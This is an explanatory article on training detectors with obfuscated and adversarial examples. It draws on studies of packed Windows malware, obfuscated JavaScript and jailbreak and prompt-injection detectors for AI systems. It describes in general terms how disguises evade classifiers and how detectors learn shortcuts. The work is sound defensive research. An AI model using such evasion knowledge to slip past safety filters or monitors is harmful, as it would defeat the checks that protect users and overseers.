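# Training Detectors on Synthetic Adversarial Examples: Learning Obfuscation Versus Overfitting to the Generator

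## Detectors, obfuscation and adversarial examples

A detector is a program that classifies inputs as malicious or benign, or as machine-made or human-made. Antivirus software does this for files, spam filters for email, and prompt filters for messages sent to a chatbot. Many detectors are machine learning models trained on labeled examples to predict their labels. People who write malware or harmful prompts respond by disguising them. A disguise that changes how an input looks but not what it does can get it past a detector trained only on undisguised examples.

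One remedy is to create disguised samples in advance and train the detector on them. A program called a generator makes these variants from known malicious samples (the seeds), and engineers add them to the training data labelled as malicious. The detector may then learn to recognise disguised samples in general. It may instead learn to recognise that one generator's output and little else, and it may get worse at catching undisguised samples.

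### From input to decision

A classifier needs its input as a list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, reduces each file to 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), a histogram of byte values, matches against 76 strings or string patterns, and 88 entries for errors and warnings from parsing the file. Other detectors don't use hand-designed features. A neural network can take a program's raw bytes as input, and some prompt filters use the internal activations of the chatbot that receives the prompt.

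The model then boils the features down to a single score, with higher meaning more suspicious. Turning the score into a decision takes a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce what it would otherwise refuse. Slightly simplified, their rule for the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau_\alpha .$$

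Here $s(x)$ is the score of input $x$, $C$ is a collection of benign inputs, and $\alpha$ is the share of benign inputs the operator is willing to flag. $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the benign scores do not exceed. With 1,000 benign inputs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is just below the tenth-highest benign score, so ten benign inputs are flagged. The calculation does not use malicious inputs.

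A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its recall (also called the true positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raise them. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has 100% recall. Security researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first and report recall at that rate. For example, the baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues has a recall of 94.48% at a 1% false positive rate.

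A detector with a 1% false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose 100,000 benign files and 300 malicious ones pass through a company's mail system in a week. The detector raises 1,000 false alarms. If its recall is 94%, it also catches 282 malicious files, so someone has to review 1,282 alarms, of which only 22% are real. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reflect this problem. It is 99.0% for this detector and 99.7% for one that never flags anything.

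Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and complains that people still do not appreciate how low a false alarm rate has to be. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found unsuitable performance measures, at least in part, in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences. Joyce and colleagues point out that many malware tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would still mean up to 100 false alarms a week in the example above.

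Besides taking up reviewers' time, false alarms can block harmless tasks and lead operators to abandon a detector. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors that screen the output of an AI agent's tools for instructions planted by an attacker. One of them, PIGuard, gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. At its default threshold, it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks in a benchmark run that contained no attacks. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, dropped a malware-scanning pilot after two years because of false positives.

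Many papers report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can hide poor recall at a low false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks caught 11.4% of them at a nominal 5% false positive rate. The attacks outscored most benign prompts, but most still fell below the threshold. At 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals averaged more than 41.6% recall across twelve families, although average AUROC reached 0.962.

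The threshold's reliability also depends on the benign data used to set it. In the same study, thresholds set to flag 5% of a tidy collection of instructions flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, for one detector run on four different chatbots. Arp and colleagues add that nobody should set a threshold on the test data, because the operator of a deployed system will not have that data. When comparing two detectors, each needs its own threshold. Retraining also shifts the scores of benign inputs, so an old threshold applied to a new model can give a quite different false positive rate.

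### Disguises that leave the label alone

Obfuscation changes an input's form while keeping its function or meaning. Here is a harmless case in the programming language Python:

```
print("Good morning")

import base64
print(base64.b64decode("R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n").decode())
```

The first version prints a greeting. The second stores the greeting in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain letters and digits, and decodes it when the program runs. Both print the same two words. But in the second version, a detector that reads the code without running it finds an imported library, a call to a decoder and a string of apparent gibberish instead of the phrase "Good morning".

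Obfuscating a program doesn't change its label, because the label depends on what the program does. Two programs that print the same greeting are equally harmless, and a program that deletes someone's files is malicious however it stores the command. Checking that the behaviour is unchanged is difficult. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so they run the original and the variant on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

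Text can also be reworded without changing its label. "The committee postponed its decision until Thursday because two members were ill" can become "With two members ill, the committee put off deciding until Thursday." A filter for harmful requests labels text by what the writer is asking for, which rewording doesn't change. For a detector of machine-written text, the label depends on where the text came from. A passage written by one language model and reworded by another is still machine-written, even if the rewording introduces an error, such as the wrong day.

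A rewrite that changes a detail such as the day is still a bad disguise, because it changes the meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examines commercial "humanizers", services that reword machine-written text so that detectors miss it, and reports that only one earlier study had examined, qualitatively, whether they preserve meaning. Benign inputs can pick up the same surface changes. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), paraphrasing human-written documents raised the false positive rate of the Binoculars text detector from 1% to 14% at a fixed threshold.

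NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "adversarial example" for a modified sample that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. An obfuscated input is therefore an adversarial example only for a detector that it fools. The encoded program stays obfuscated whatever a detector predicts, but it stops being an adversarial example if retraining corrects the detector's mistake.

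### Changing the numbers or changing the thing

An attacker can change either an object or the list of features computed from it. Pierazzi and colleagues call the world of actual files, texts and images the problem space, and the world of feature lists the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x$, so $\varphi(z) = x$. A feature-space attack looks for a list of changes $\delta$ such that the detector mislabels $x + \delta$, without changing $z$. A problem-space attack edits $z$ and then recomputes the features.

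The feature-space version is much easier to compute, but its weakness is that $\varphi$ generally has no inverse. A toy detector might use three features: file length, number of readable words, and number of imported libraries. An optimiser might lower the score by changing the word count from two to zero and leaving the other two features unchanged. Encoding the greeting removes the words, but it also lengthens the file and adds an import. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. Some combinations of feature values don't correspond to any working program.

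For a problem-space attack, they list four things to specify: which edits are available, what behaviour must survive, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether simple clean-up such as deleting unused code would undo it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) separates realism from where the attack starts. An attack is realistic if its output respects the limits of the domain, whichever space it searched.

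Generators also differ in how they choose edits. An unguided generator applies them at random. A guided generator uses the detector's score or gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input raises the detector's error fastest) to favor edits that make the input harder to detect. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so a guided generator for them tries an edit, runs the detector again, and keeps the edit if the score fell.

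Training on guided adversarial examples can work much better than training on random ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested both on neural networks that read handwritten digits. A network with no adversarial training misread 89.4% of images whose pixels had been nudged along the gradient's sign. Training on such guided images cut the error to 17.9%, while training on random nudges within the same limit left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. They argue that a random nudge pushes some pixels towards a mistake and others away from it, so on average the pushes cancel and few of the training images are hard. The experiment is old and concerns images, but Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, also found guided examples far more useful than random ones.

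### Two ways of training on attacks

In adversarial retraining, engineers train a detector, run a generator on some seeds, add the resulting examples to the training set with their correct labels, and train once more. In adversarial training proper, the generator attacks the current model at each training step, and the model's parameters change in response before the next batch of attacks. Papers often call retraining "adversarial training", and Bostani and colleagues criticise much earlier malware work for relying on retraining alone.

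Retraining is popular because it takes little compute. Lucas and colleagues estimated that a single pass of full adversarial training would take about 31 years if it used an existing malware attack unmodified and processed one file at a time. They cut such runs to days with faster attacks and over 140 parallel workers. The drawback of retraining is that its examples exploit the first detector's mistakes, and the retrained detector may make different ones that nobody has searched for.

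Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the formula most later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. A training example consists of an input $x$ and its true label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from the true label. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimization.

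For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually limits how much each pixel's value may change. Such a limit does not make sense for programs, because changing one byte can break the file. Lucas and colleagues therefore replace $x+\delta$ with a variant $x'$ from a set $P(x)$ of versions that behave like the original. In both cases, a low worst-case loss protects only against changes inside the set. The generator also finds only some of the worst cases, because an exhaustive search is infeasible.

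The min-max formula contains no separate term for undisguised inputs. Many training schemes add one:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\lambda \max_{x'\in P(x)} L\big(f(x',\theta),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x,\theta)$ is the output of the detector with parameters $\theta$, the sum runs over the training examples, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the min-max objective. Lucas and colleagues give 0.5 as the common choice. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea in 2014 with a weight $\alpha$ on the clean term, so their $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\lambda$ and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the false positive rate.

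The weight $\lambda$ controls how much disguised files contribute to the combined loss. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the true label. If the detector gives a malicious file a 90% chance of being malicious, the loss is 0.11. If it gives the disguised version 20%, the loss is 1.61. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined loss is 0.86, nearly all of it from the disguised version. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 0.26, and the undisguised file accounts for more than a third. Adversarial retraining sets $\lambda$ implicitly. If $M$ adversarial examples are added to $N$ clean ones and all count equally, the average loss on the adversarial examples has weight $M/(M+N)$.

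NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, and in the same passage lists decreased accuracy as one of its limitations. For a detector, that leaves three quantities to track. Fix a false positive rate, give the detectors before and after augmentation each their own threshold at that rate, and measure

$$\Delta_k = \text{recall}_k(\text{after}) - \text{recall}_k(\text{before}), \qquad k \in \{\text{known disguises},\ \text{new disguises},\ \text{plain samples}\}.$$

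Augmentation can change a detector's recall on three kinds of malicious input. Known disguises come from the generator used in training, applied to seeds the detector has not seen. New disguises come from another source, and plain samples have no disguise. If the detector has learned to detect malicious inputs despite obfuscation, recall rises on both known and new disguises and stays about the same on plain samples. If it has overfitted to the generator, recall rises on known disguises but stays about the same or falls on new ones, whatever happens on plain samples.

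## What a detector learns from an obfuscated example

A detector can learn three things from a disguised malicious sample: the malicious behaviour, which survives the disguise; general signs of obfuscation, such as scrambled text; and the marks of the particular generator that made the sample. Any of these can help it predict the training label, but some are much more useful than others once the detector is in use.

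In the Base64 greeting, the behaviour is printing, and the encoded string and decoder call are signs of obfuscation. If a script makes a thousand such files and ends each one with an empty comment line, that line perfectly identifies the script's output even though it hides nothing.

Behaviour is the best thing for a detector to learn, because an attacker can change the obfuscation but the malware still has to do its harm. Behaviour also separates malware from the many benign programs that use the same obfuscation. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a Google tool for reversing JavaScript obfuscation, notes that companies obfuscate code to protect proprietary algorithms and sensitive details such as IP addresses.

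General signs of obfuscation help a detector catch some new attackers, because many obfuscation methods leave random-looking bytes and few readable words. These signs don't help against attackers who use no obfuscation, and they also make legitimate software look suspicious if a company has obfuscated it to protect the code.

Learning the marks that a generator leaves in its output helps a detector only against attackers who use the same generator. If the engineers wrote the generator themselves, probably no attacker uses it. If it is a commercial product, legitimate customers' programs also contain the marks, and the detector may flag those programs.

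Ordinary training does not favour behaviour over the other two features, because any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss. Behaviour is also often the hardest to extract from a file without running it. A prompt classifier can similarly go wrong by learning which dataset a prompt came from.

### How added examples change the clues

The likelihood ratio of a clue measures how strongly it points to malice:

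$$\text{LR}(c) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{malicious})}{P(c \mid \text{benign})}$$

The likelihood ratio of a clue $c$ is the share of malicious samples that have it divided by the share of benign samples that have it. The clue is evidence that a file is malicious if the ratio is above 1, and that it is benign if the ratio is below 1. Multiplying the odds that a file is malicious by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the clue.

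A hypothetical training set contains 1,000 malicious samples, 200 of them obfuscated, and 1,000 benign samples, 50 of them obfuscated. Engineers first add one obfuscated copy of each malicious sample, then one of each benign sample.

| Training set | Malicious (obfuscated / plain) | Benign (obfuscated / plain) | Ratio if obfuscated | Ratio if plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 / 800 | 50 / 950 | 4 | 0.84 |
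| With malicious copies | 1,200 / 800 | 50 / 950 | 12 | 0.42 |
| With malicious and benign copies | 1,200 / 800 | 1,050 / 950 | 1.14 | 0.84 |

In the original set, obfuscation is moderate evidence that a sample is malicious, and plainness is little evidence either way. Adding obfuscated copies of only the malicious samples triples the likelihood ratio for obfuscated samples and halves it for plain ones, so plainness becomes evidence that a sample is benign. The plain malware hasn't changed, but a detector that uses this clue will now give it lower odds of being malicious.

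Setting a new threshold doesn't solve this. In the original set, an obfuscated file's odds of being malware are 4.75 times those of an otherwise identical plain file. After the one-sided addition, they are 28.5 times as high. Obfuscated benign files therefore score higher relative to all plain files. They make up 5% of benign files, so at a 1% false positive rate they can account for all the permitted false positives. The threshold then has to be above most of their scores, and the detector catches less plain malware. The damage is smaller if other features identify plain malware with near certainty, because halving very high odds changes little.

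Adding benign copies as well restores the ratio for plain samples exactly. If a share $a$ of malicious samples and a share $b$ of benign samples start out obfuscated, one obfuscated copy of every sample gives

$$\text{LR}(\text{obfuscated}) = \frac{1+a}{1+b}, \qquad \text{LR}(\text{plain}) = \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The ratio for plain samples is unchanged, but the ratio for obfuscated samples cannot exceed 2, however strong the clue was originally. In the example, it falls from 4 to 1.14, so the detector has lost a real clue.

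Adding generated copies of benign samples also keeps the generator's marks from revealing the label, provided the same generator makes the benign and malicious copies. Suppose every generated copy ends with an empty comment line. If only malicious samples are copied, half of the malicious samples have that line and no benign sample does, which makes it the strongest clue in the training set. If the same script also copies the benign samples, half of each class has the line, so the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes is 1. If a different generator makes the benign copies, each generator's marks still reveal the label.

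The right choice depends on where the detector will be used. Obfuscating both benign and malicious training files makes sense if users run protected commercial software, or if attackers can easily switch between obfuscated and plain files. Adding only obfuscated malware is defensible if none of the benign files the detector will see use that obfuscation, and if something else catches plain malware. A company that runs only its own unobfuscated programs might be in that position.

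A compromise is to add obfuscated copies of both malicious and benign samples and weight them. If each obfuscated malicious sample counts as 1/6 of a sample and each obfuscated benign one as 1/21, the ratios return to 4 and 0.84, and the detector still trains on a wide range of obfuscated content. But the weights are only as accurate as the engineers' estimate of how common obfuscation is, and attackers can change how often they obfuscate at any time.

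Estimates of that share differ a lot for packing, a common form of obfuscation that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches code to restore it when it runs. *Unpacking Packed Malware* (Vigna, 2017) observed recent programs as they ran and found packing in 37% of malware and 6% of benign software, a likelihood ratio of about 6. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found it in 75% of the malware from a security company's customers and up to 50% of the benign files, a ratio of 1.5. Counts in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024), for a dataset from 2019 and 2020, give 61.6% and 52.2%, a ratio of 1.18. The papers used different sources and methods of recognising packing, so these figures don't show a clean trend. But a detector that weighted packing by the 2017 ratio would do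 badly on the later files.

Obfuscation would also be a poor test on its own in the mail system described earlier. With the shares from the invented example, flagging every obfuscated file would catch 60 malicious files a week and raise 5,000 false alarms.

### Packed programs

Experiments on packed programs show that a small amount of one-sided data can create the problem. In *When Malware Is Packing Heat*, Balzarotti and Vigna (2018) trained detectors on 5,173 malicious and 5,173 benign programs. No benign program was packed, and they raised the packed share of the malware in steps from 0% to 100%. The false positive rate on packed benign programs rose from 7% to 52%, and it had already reached 20% when only 258 of the malicious programs were packed. Average accuracy meanwhile rose from 94.6% to 96.8%, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have thought the detector was improving.

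Aghakhani and colleagues studied 50,724 Windows programs using 56,543 features taken from the files without running them. A detector trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs but 23.4% of packed ones.

Commercial products have a similar bias. In 2013, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara uploaded almost 8,000 Windows system files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus tools. According to Vigna, who helped conduct the test, no tool flagged them. The researchers then packed the files with four packers and uploaded the packed files that still worked, about 16,000 in total. According to Balzarotti and Vigna, the share flagged by at least ten tools was 0% for UPX, 73% for BEP, 98.7% for NsPack and 99.9% for Upack.

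So the tools were not reacting to packing itself. They may have treated some packers as signs of malware and UPX as harmless, or they may have unpacked the UPX files and scanned the contents. The test can't show how much of this came from machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Vigna also warns that the tools on VirusTotal do not run in their most effective configuration.

The bias persisted after that test. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted programs packed with ten packers to six VirusTotal engines that use machine learning without running the file. Depending on the engine and packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs. Gibert and colleagues tested eight such engines for their 2024 paper, and all eight flagged more than three quarters of the benign programs protected with Enigma, a commercial product. The six engines that returned results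 for UPX flagged between 2% and 49% of the benign programs packed with it.

#### Packers as labels

Even when both classes are packed, a detector can learn to recognize the packers if each class has its own. Aghakhani and colleagues packed benign programs with four packers and malicious ones with five others, trained a detector, and then swapped the two sets of packers at test time. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57% for every way of dividing the packers. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, but the detector had learned to tell the classes apart by their packers, so the swap made nearly every answer wrong.

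Gibert and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of eight packers and obfuscation tools and five kinds of detector. One was LightGBM, which is built from decision trees. It caught none of the malware packed with UPX, which had appeared only on benign programs in training. It also flagged every benign program disguised with two of the tools it had seen only on malware.

In both studies, models trained to identify the packer were right more than 99% of the time. If packer and label are correlated in the training data, a detector can use the packer as an almost perfect shortcut.

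#### What balanced training leaves

Gibert and colleagues also tried the remedy from the invented example. They added 18,000 packed programs of each class to a training set of 18,000 malicious and 18,000 benign unpacked programs. Across the five detectors, recall on unpacked malware fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the false positive rate on unpacked benign programs changed by at most one point. When they added only packed malware, the detectors caught more malware but flagged more benign programs. Adding only packed benign programs had the opposite effect.

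The benefit for packed programs was uneven. LightGBM's accuracy on benign programs packed with UPX rose from 73% to 88%, but its recall on malware disguised with one of the other tools dropped from 31% to 10%. The added programs were already packed when collected from the wild, so they may not have included any of that tool's output.

It matters that these programs were added to the training set without replacing others. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the training set at a fixed size and replaced unpacked benign programs with packed ones. False positives on unpacked benign programs rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as the training set contained fewer of them.

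Their detectors still did better than many researchers would have expected when packers were spread evenly over both classes. Trained and tested on a single packer, they wrongly flagged 3.5% to 9.9% of benign programs and missed 2.7% to 8.9% of malicious ones. Some useful information evidently survives packing, but much of it doesn't describe the program's behaviour. For example, most packers leave the Rich header in place, a record of the tools that built the original program. For programs packed with Themida, a commercial protector, a detector using only that record reached 89% accuracy.

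Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, looked more closely at which clues replace packing. They used the same collection of programs and trained a newer kind of neural network on six mixtures, raising the packed share of the benign programs from 0% to 100%. For each detector, they built a small decision tree that imitated its decisions and examined the tree's most important features by hand.

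When the training set contained no packed benign programs, the top feature in four of five runs was a byte pattern left by a compiler. It appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 unpacked benign programs and in fewer than 400 packed malicious ones. When the training set included packed benign programs, the most important features were mostly fragments of digital certificates, which were more common in benign programs. These fragments still ranked highest when every program was packed. Mohammed and Zhang counted 85% to 90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour. A second type of detector gave similar results.

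The percentage is rough because the imitation tree only approximates the detector. A missing certificate may be a good clue in practice, but it isn't behaviour. Removing one shortcut from the data evidently led the detector to learn another. Neither this study nor that of Aghakhani and colleagues can show what happens to recall on unpacked malware, because all the malware in their shared collection is packed.

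#### Packers the detector has not seen

Detectors that rely on such remnants can fail when a new packer removes them. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on eight packers and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each of the nine in turn. Six of the tests went fairly well. In the other three, the detector wrongly flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of benign programs, while its miss rate stayed below 5% throughout.

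These errors were false alarms because the detector had learned to recognize features of benign programs. Headers of a compressed archive format, for instance, appear in 39% of the benign programs in the collection and 4% of the malicious ones, and most packers leave them readable. The detector with the 83% false positive rate relied on version information stored in the file. The packer held out of its training strips that information, so benign programs packed with it lacked the feature the detector used to identify them as benign.

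Detectors made the opposite error on malware from real attackers. A detector trained evenly on the nine packers missed about 42% of the packed in-the-wild malware from the security company and a public dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware authors often prefer their own packers.

In experiments by Gibert and colleagues, detection rates fell much further for some unfamiliar packers than for others. LightGBM caught 99% of malware packed with one tool after training on that tool's output, but 23% after training on the other seven tools instead. For UPX, the figures were 99% and 92.5%. A good result on one held-out packer is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

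### Obfuscated JavaScript

In JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, whether obfuscation is a strong sign of malice depends on what counts as obfuscation. ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated* reports obfuscation in 25% of malicious scripts and on 0.5% of the 20,000 top-ranking websites. These figures suggest a strong sign, although one counts scripts and the other counts sites. However, many sites also minify their scripts, stripping out spaces and shortening names so that pages load faster. *Nowhere to Hide* (Ngan, Konkialla and Shafiq, 2022) cites a survey of 100,000 websites that found minification in 38% of scripts and obfuscation in under 1%, so a detector that confuses the two would flag much of the web. *ScriptNet* (Stokes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier study which concluded that obfuscation alone cannot identify malicious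 scripts.

Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, measured how obfuscating only the malicious scripts in a training set affects the detection of plain malware. They used four published detectors and six script transformations, including minification. They trained each detector first on 20,000 scripts as collected, then on a set of the same size in which every malicious script was obfuscated and no benign script was.

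| Detector | Plain malware caught, ordinary training | Plain malware caught, one-sided training | Obfuscated benign scripts cleared, one-sided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 99.7% | 82.6% | 14.3% |
| ZOZZLE | 99.4% | 55.4% | 19.8% |
| JAST | 99.8% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| JSTAP | 99.5% | 14.0% | 18.6% |

All four detectors caught 100% of the obfuscated malware after one-sided training. A test set of only obfuscated malware and plain benign scripts would have made that training look successful.

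Ren and colleagues didn't fix the false positive rate, but a better threshold would not solve JSTAP's failure to detect most plain malware. About 81% of obfuscated benign scripts scored above its threshold, and 86% of plain malware scored below it. A threshold low enough to catch most of the plain malware would therefore flag at least 81% of the obfuscated benign scripts.

The experiment is an extreme case because the training set contained no plain malware, whereas engineers who add obfuscated copies normally keep the originals. The "plain" scripts were used as collected, and Ren and colleagues could not be sure which of them were already obfuscated. Their study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size.

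They also trained detectors with both classes obfuscated. When training and test scripts went through the same transformation, JSTAP missed 0.5% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of benign scripts. When the transformations differed, error rates were about the same as with no obfuscated training data, and JSTAP missed roughly a fifth of the malware. Obfuscating both classes the same way prevents a detector from using obfuscation as a proxy for the label, but it didn't make these detectors recognise malicious behaviour under a transformation absent from their training data.

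Ren and colleagues listed the ten most important code patterns for JSTAP after training it on plain scripts and again after training it on one kind of obfuscated script. The two lists have no patterns in common. We would expect some overlap if the detector had been tracking behaviour that survives obfuscation.

Antivirus engines on VirusTotal treated obfuscated scripts quite differently from packed programs. Eight engines missed 0.8% of the malicious scripts on average before obfuscation and between 34% and 51% afterwards, depending on the transformation. Apart from four detectors and one transformation, they rarely flagged obfuscated benign scripts, perhaps because obfuscation is too common on legitimate websites for vendors to treat it as suspicious. A product's bias on one type of file therefore doesn't predict its bias on another.

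### Getting at the behaviour

Some obfuscation leaves nothing in the file for a detector to learn from. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, and trained a detector on benign and malicious programs packed with it. The detector reached 73% accuracy, almost entirely from file size and overall randomness, because the benign programs in the collection happened to be larger. With those two features removed and the remaining ones selected again on a balanced set, accuracy was 50%. More examples from that packer would not have helped, because encryption had hidden the information the detector needed.

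One way around this is to remove the obfuscation before classifying the code. *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a system for JavaScript in which a language model does this and a second model classifies the recovered code.

Another approach is to run the program and record what it does. Ngan and colleagues tested this on scripts that identify website visitors by the characteristics of their browsers. They replaced scripts on 1,000 websites with obfuscated versions and compared a detector's decisions before and after. Some obfuscation tools hid scripts from the part of the detector that reads code, but the part that records scripts' actions still caught them. Together the two parts reached 99.8% accuracy. But these scripts weren't designed to avoid observation, whereas malware often checks whether it is running in a test environment and behaves harmlessly if it is.

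Running files is also slow. Stokes and colleagues explain that each file needs a virtual machine reset to a clean state, which takes vast computing resources for a large email service. General signs of obfuscation can help here even if they are a poor basis for a verdict. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, 2025) describes packing detection as a way to choose which files should go through computationally intensive unpacking. A legitimate packed program then uses some computing time, and its owner sees a false alarm only if the unpacked code also looks malicious.

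## Why training on attacks can make a detector more robust

Unpacking or running every file is often too slow, so engineers also train detectors on disguised samples. If a disguise changes the detector's classification but not what the file does, the detector was relying on features that don't determine the label. Once the disguised file is in the training data with its true label, relying on those features increases the loss. Training therefore moves the detector towards features that the disguise doesn't change, so similar disguises help attackers less.

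This argument has four premises, any of which can be false: disguising an example doesn't change its correct label, the disguised examples expose features that the detector wrongly relies on, the model can represent a better rule, and attackers' disguises resemble the ones in training.

### What goes wrong when a premise is false

If the disguise changes the label, training makes the detector ignore differences that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct digit for 87% of test images even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers altered images by hand within that limit, people read a different digit in 88% of them. The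 network mostly kept its original answer, so it agreed with people on only 12% of these images. It agreed with them on 60% of the images that an algorithm had altered. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet protected against label-changing alterations without losing protection against those that leave the label unchanged.

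For malware, the equivalent problem occurs when the generator breaks the program. A file that no longer runs does no harm, but it still enters the training set labeled "malicious". Lucas and colleagues found and fixed a bug in their attack code that sometimes changed the same bytes more than once, which may have broken some programs.

Examples that don't expose a mistake do little harm, but they teach the detector little because their loss is already close to zero. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) reports that a few bytes at the end of a malicious file, chosen using the detector's gradient, fooled a raw-byte detector in up to 60% of cases. This kind of mistake is worth exposing because those bytes don't affect what the program does, so no sound rule would depend on them.

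Whether a disguised file gets past the detector also depends on the detection threshold. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore uses attacks at thresholds for three false positive rates and combines the files that got past the detector at each threshold into one training set.

Informative examples help only if the model can represent a better rule. Sometimes no model can, as with the fully encrypted programs described earlier, which contain almost nothing to learn from. In other cases the model is too simple. For example, attackers may hide malicious apps by inserting code from benign ones. A linear detector gives each feature one fixed weight, so if it learns to discount that code in malware, it also discounts it in benign apps. A more flexible model can limit the discount to apps that also have certain malicious features.

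In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android malware detectors against attacks of this sort. They measured the change in performance on undisguised apps with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. Two linear detectors lost 8.0 and 17.9 points out of 100. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost 1.5, and one neural network gained 0.7. Flexibility can't fully explain these differences, because another neural network lost 10.9.

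Training protects against the changes that the generator tries, but an attacker may have others. When McFadden and colleagues withheld half of the available code fragments from training, attacks limited to the fragments used in training succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for attacks that could draw on the full set.

### A test on Windows malware

Lucas and colleagues tested adversarial training on detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Their dataset has 278,316 Windows programs from 2020, roughly half of them malicious. They labeled a program malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it and benign if none did, which excluded ambiguous cases.

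They started from MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file. After ordinary training, it already had a recall of 96.1% at a 0.1% false positive rate. They then trained it further in batches of eight programs, four of them original and four that a generator had just altered to fool the current version of the network. One pass through the training data took 55,000 batches.

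The generator could alter only programs that were unpacked, that standard software could translate back into instructions, and that MalConv classified correctly with high confidence. In the training set, 69,743 malicious and 31,421 benign programs qualified. Because the generator altered programs of both classes, the traces it left were a much weaker clue to the label than if it had altered only malware. The large number of original programs also mattered. Lucas and colleagues point out that with only a few, the network could have memorised bytes that the generator never changes and used them to recognise every variant.

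The researchers used three types of attack. Replacement attacks swap instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement attacks move blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fill the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Appending attacks put bytes that never run at the end of the file. The last two make the file bigger, and the researchers capped the added size at 1%, 3% or 5%. Averaged over those limits, displacement fooled the original network 90% of the time and appending 84%. Replacement fooled it 26% of the time.

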